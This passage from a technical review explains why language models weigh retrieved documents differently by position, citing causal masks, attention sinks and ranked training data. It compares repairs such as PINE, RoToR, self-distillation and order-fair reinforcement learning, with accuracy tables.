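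| Model | Accuracy, causal mask (%) | Gap, causal mask (points) | Accuracy, two-way attention (%) | Gap, two-way attention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.1 | 8.1 | 30.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.1 | 4.5 | 44.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.2 | 4.4 | 52.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 3.8 | 63.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.3 | 2.7 | 64.9 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.1 | 3.7 | 40.9 | 1.0 |
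| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.6 | 3.7 | 59.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 3.4 | 65.5 | 2.6 |

Two-way attention raised accuracy and shrank the gap for all eight models. The average gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.6. Some of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, but they all go in the same direction. This is good evidence that the mask causes part of the order effect in questions of this kind.

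But the mask can't be the only cause, because an order effect also appears in Flan-T5, an older family of models whose encoder has always used two-way attention and so reads all the documents at once. Four of its five sizes scored 3.5 to 4.7 points higher with the forward order than with the backward order. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Flan-T5's training data, since other models with the same structure did not show it.

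### Models trained from scratch on recall tasks

To find out what training contributes, one has to control the training, which isn't feasible for a commercial model. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, did it with three small models: two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each started with random weights and trained on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns. They used three tasks, two of them borrowed from psychologists' experiments on human memory:

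- In free recall, the model must repeat the whole list in any order, so every item matters equally.
- In running span, it must repeat only the last *n* items, where *n* varies at random from 1 to 7, so later items matter more.
- In the combined task, it must do both.

Free recall produced primacy in the order of the answers. The models tended to begin with the first item and continue in order, and their recall was close to perfect throughout the list. Running span produced recency. With the combined task, the two GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it began its answers at either end of the list. Further tests, in which the models filled in gaps in a sequence of symbols, gave the same three patterns.

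Recency follows from what the task rewards. Primacy is harder to explain, because free recall gives no item an advantage. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which has no causal mask but also reads from left to right, showed strong primacy. T5, which reads in both directions, showed none. These networks differ in many other ways, but the result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that a backward-only network is biased toward the start even when its training data aren't.

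They also tested the role of attention sinks, the first few tokens of a sequence, which draw a very large share of attention in many transformers whatever they contain. They disrupted the layers in which the first token received more than 80 percent of the attention in some part of the layer. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first item, while running span did not change significantly. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve. Because the disruption impaired GPT-2's recall across the whole list, the sinks seem to support recall of distant items in general as well as cause primacy.

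This shows that a U-shaped curve can arise from training on a mixture of demands, without any loss of information or any natural language. It does not establish whether real models train on the same mixture. The researchers chose the two demands by hand, and they note that other mixtures could produce the same curve.

### How a model learns position as a clue from ranked documents

Further training on retrieved documents can add its own position bias. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, argue that a model trained on documents in search order learns to treat a document's position as evidence about its content. Builders commonly make training examples by inserting the gold document at a random position among distractors kept in search-rank order, so the distractors that look most like an answer appear near the top.

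Suppose, for example, that a gold document looks like an answer 90 percent of the time in any position, while a distractor does so 60 percent of the time in first place and 10 percent of the time in last place. A gold document is then 1.5 times as likely as a distractor to look like an answer in first place (0.9/0.6), and 9 times as likely in last place (0.9/0.1). If the first and last documents look equally good, and the gold document is equally likely to be in either position, the last is six times as likely as the first to be gold. A model that learns its training data perfectly will therefore give less weight to documents at the top of the list.

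Ma and colleagues prove the general result that an ideal reader weights each document by how often the gold document appears in that position, multiplied by the likelihood ratio in the example. If the gold document is equally likely to be in any position and the distractors are shuffled, neither factor depends on position, so the ideal reader ignores order.

They tested the prediction on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, by changing only the arrangement of its training documents. Putting the distractors in search order tilted the position curve towards the end of the prompt. Placing the gold document only in positions 11 to 20 tilted it further, and reversing the distractors tilted it back. The tilt from search order appeared again when they trained the model on correct answers instead of answers it had generated. All four results went in the predicted direction. Compared with the model before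 this training, training on ranked documents lowered accuracy when the gold document came first, by 4.1 points with generated answers and 4.9 points with correct ones.

The discounting is a mistake only if the model later works on documents arranged differently than in training. Real searches often put the gold document at the top, and in Ma and colleagues' own retrieval test it came first for about 40 percent of the questions. An ideal reader trained on unaltered search results would therefore have a reason to favour the top as well as a reason to discount it.

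### Repairs that change attention or position numbers

If order enters a model only through the mask and the position encodings, then changing both should remove position sensitivity without any training. Wang and colleagues designed PINE (position-invariant inference) to do this, so it also tests whether the mask and encodings cause the sensitivity.

1. Every document can attend to every other document, while the order of words within a document still matters.
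2. When the network updates a document's tokens, it gives that document the last position numbers, as if it stood at the end of the list.
3. It sorts the other documents by how strongly the current one attends to them, leaving position out of the calculation, and gives the more important ones closer positions.
4. It does the same for the tokens after the documents, including those of the answer.

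None of PINE's steps uses the order of the documents in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues prove that its output can't depend on that order. PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points when models had to judge which of two pieces of reasoning was better.

Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, found that document order can still affect PINE's output in practice, despite the proof that it shouldn't. PINE sorts documents by attention scores computed without position encodings, and these scores are sometimes too close together for 16-bit arithmetic to separate. With 30 documents, only 17 of the scores were distinct on average, and ties may go to whichever document came first in the prompt. PINE also re-sorts the documents for every token, every layer and every part of the attention calculation, which produces arrangements of position numbers unlike any in the model's training.

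RoToR sorts the documents once, by a rule that doesn't depend on their order in the prompt, such as alphabetical order, and treats the sorted list as a circle. Each document in turn counts as the last on the circle, while the question and answer always use the same sorted list. With 30 documents, RoToR took 43 percent less time than PINE. The table gives percent accuracy on the 2,655 questions of the 2023 experiment on moving a gold passage, with 20 unnumbered passages per question.

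| Model | Method | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 54.8 | 52.6 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PINE | 56.2 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RoToR | 61.4 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | None | 72.5 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | PINE | 59.1 | 59.4 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | RoToR | 62.6 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 62.7 |

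Both methods nearly flattened the curves, which supports the view that order enters only through the mask and the encodings. For Llama-3.1-8B they also raised accuracy at every position of the gold passage. For Qwen1.5-7B they removed the advantage of having the gold passage first, and RoToR scored about 10 points lower there than the unmodified model. On these figures, the unmodified model would do better overall if the gold passage came first in more than about 37 percent of questions. A decent search engine may well rank it first that often, so removing the position bias could lower this model's accuracy.

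Equal accuracy at every position is of little use if that accuracy is low. An earlier method, Set-Based Prompting, prevents attention between documents and gives them all the same position numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 26.3 percent at all five positions, about half the unmodified model's accuracy.

The invariance also depends on how the documents are labelled. In Yuan and Yuan's tests, a variant of PINE that acts only while the model reads the prompt gave identical results for reordered answer options in all 744 checks, as long as the text of each option stayed the same. It lost its invariance when they put letters in front of the options, because an option that moves from second to fourth place changes its prefix from B to D, which changes its text. The variant was also less accurate than a single ordinary call, by 6.4 points on Gemma-4-31B and 3.4 on Olmo-3-7B. It did not apply to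 four of their seven models, which combine attention with other kinds of layer that also process text in sequence.

Numbering the retrieved documents would probably break PINE's invariance, and perhaps RoToR's too. If each document begins with its number, sorting alphabetically mostly restores the order of the prompt. On MMLU, where options have letters, the accuracy of both PINE and RoToR on Llama-3.1-8B varied across orders with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, not far below the unmodified model's 1.0. With the options in their original order, PINE and RoToR also lost 3.5 and 5.1 points of accuracy respectively, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to options such as "none of the above" that only make sense in a certain place. To fix this, they run both the unmodified model and RoToR and take the more confident answer, with a bonus for the unmodified model. This restored the accuracy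 but also brought back nearly all of the variation (0.9 points).

### Repairs that retrain the model

Ma and colleagues' method, exchangeable self-distillation, changes the training data but not the model's structure. It puts the gold document in a random position among 20 documents and shuffles the distractors. The training target is the model's own answer when given only the gold document, so the model learns to answer as if the other 19 were absent. The training data must identify which document holds the answer, but need not include the answer itself. For Vicuna-7B, training used 2,287 questions, adjusted an add-on with 0.25 percent as many parameters as the model, and took 51 minutes on one graphics card.

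The table gives accuracy with 20 documents, on 735 questions for Vicuna-7B and 452 for Qwen2.5-7B. CORD is an earlier training method that Ma and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison. It rewards consistent answers across document orders but keeps some training documents in search order.

| Model | Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
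| Vicuna-7B | CORD | 47.5 | 56.7 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 60.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | Self-distillation | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 67.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CORD | 63.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-distillation | 73.5 | 69.5 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 70.9 |

Self-distillation removed the drop in accuracy at middle positions on both models. In 12 comparisons across six models and 10 to 30 documents, it significantly raised both average and worst-position accuracy. The two training methods have nearly the same average accuracy. But CORD lost accuracy in the first position on both models, as the argument about ranked documents predicts, and self-distillation was clearly more accurate than CORD in the worst position with 20 or 30 documents.

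A higher curve isn't always flatter. Vicuna-7B's curve went from a U shape to a slope, but its spread across positions hardly changed. The spread fell significantly in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and three curves could not be distinguished from flat ones.

The method supports training data as a cause, because new data changed the curve while the mask stayed the same, but it doesn't rule out the mask as another cause. Ma and colleagues measured how much extra attention early tokens receive because of the mask and found the same amount before and after training. After training, the parts of the network that pick out the gold document depended more on content and less on position, so content outweighed the mask's bias toward early tokens, which was still present.

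Other attempts to train away order sensitivity have made models more consistent but less accurate. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight random orders of every example. They measured the consistency rate, the share of eight orders that give the most common answer. On questions with search results, training Llama-3.2-3B this way raised consistency from 81.2 to 86.5 percent and lowered accuracy from 58.8 to 56.3 percent, compared with training on one order. On school mathematics problems, consistency rose by only 2.1 points and accuracy fell from 22.8 to 14.4 percent. Some of the gain in consistency must therefore come from giving the same wrong answer across more orders.

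They propose reinforcement learning instead, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each question appears in several orders, and an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two quantities decide how strongly training reinforces an answer:

- the group advantage, which is the share of the question's orders answered correctly minus the average share over all questions in the batch;
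- the individual advantage, which is the answer's own reward minus its question's share.

A setting *α* between 0 and 1 weights the group and individual scores as *α* × group + (1 − *α*) × individual. Suppose a batch has two questions in four orders each, and the model gets one question right in every order and the other in only one. The shares of right answers are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. With *α* = 0, the four answers to the first question get no reinforcement, because none is better than the others. With *α* = 0.5, each of them gets +0.19, the one right answer to the second question also gets +0.19, and the three wrong answers each get −0.31.

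The right answers are equal in this example because, at *α* = 0.5, the question's share cancels out of the sum and leaves half of the reward minus the average. The method then just rewards right answers in random orders. When *α* is above 0.5, an answer also gets extra credit if it belongs to a question that the model gets right in most orders. A question that the model gets wrong in every order receives no reward for consistency, which avoids the main fault of the simpler training.

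Chu and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy and consistency on mathematics, classification and questions with search results, for three types of model. It needs answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, so it suits factual questions better than long answers with citations. The success of both methods suggests that training shapes much of the effect, but the reinforcement learning results are weaker evidence about the cause than Ma and colleagues' experiments, because rewarding right answers could offset a bias from any source.

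### Position sensitivity that remains

None of these repairs removes position sensitivity entirely in practice. PINE and RoToR come closest because their calculations guarantee invariance, but only for documents whose text doesn't change when they move. Even then, RoToR's scores for Qwen1.5-7B with 30 documents ranged from 57.0 to 62.8 percent across positions. If the prompts contained the same documents, exact invariance would have produced identical scores, so some dependence on order must have remained in the program or the test.

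After self-distillation, Vicuna-7B's accuracy still varied with the position of the relevant document, which helped Ma and colleagues separate the causes within a single model. They suspected that distance caused the remaining slope, because accuracy with the relevant document first, relative to last, fell by 14 to 24 points per thousand tokens as prompts got longer, both with and without training. To test this, they kept the trained model, the documents and their order the same, but shrank the step between position numbers inside the documents to three quarters of its normal size, which makes the model treat distant text as closer.

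The slope nearly vanished, and on the 735 test questions, accuracy with the answer document first rose by 8.0 points while the standard deviation across positions fell from 4.1 to 1.3. In the untrained model, the same change deepened the U-shaped accuracy curve because it raised accuracy at the start but not in the middle. So in Vicuna-7B, the position encoding caused the weakness on distant text, and only training repaired accuracy in the middle. Qwen2.5-7B lost no accuracy with the answer document first as prompts grew, so even the encoding's effect varies from model to model.

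Shrinking the step made the trained model worse at copying random codes exactly. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 73.8 percent, and it often missed a character or two. Retraining with a version that leaves the spacing inside each document unchanged raised copying accuracy to 92.6 percent and kept the standard deviation at 1.9.

Ma and colleagues also trained the model with a layout in which every document is the same distance from the question, so its curve is flat by construction. This model scored 51.2 percent on 50 questions, against 55.2 percent for ordinary self-distillation, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Training took about six hours of computing.

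The studies of these repairs plotted position curves by moving the gold document through a fixed set of distractors, so they don't show whether rearranging the distractors would still change answers. They also scored only answers, so citations may still depend on order.
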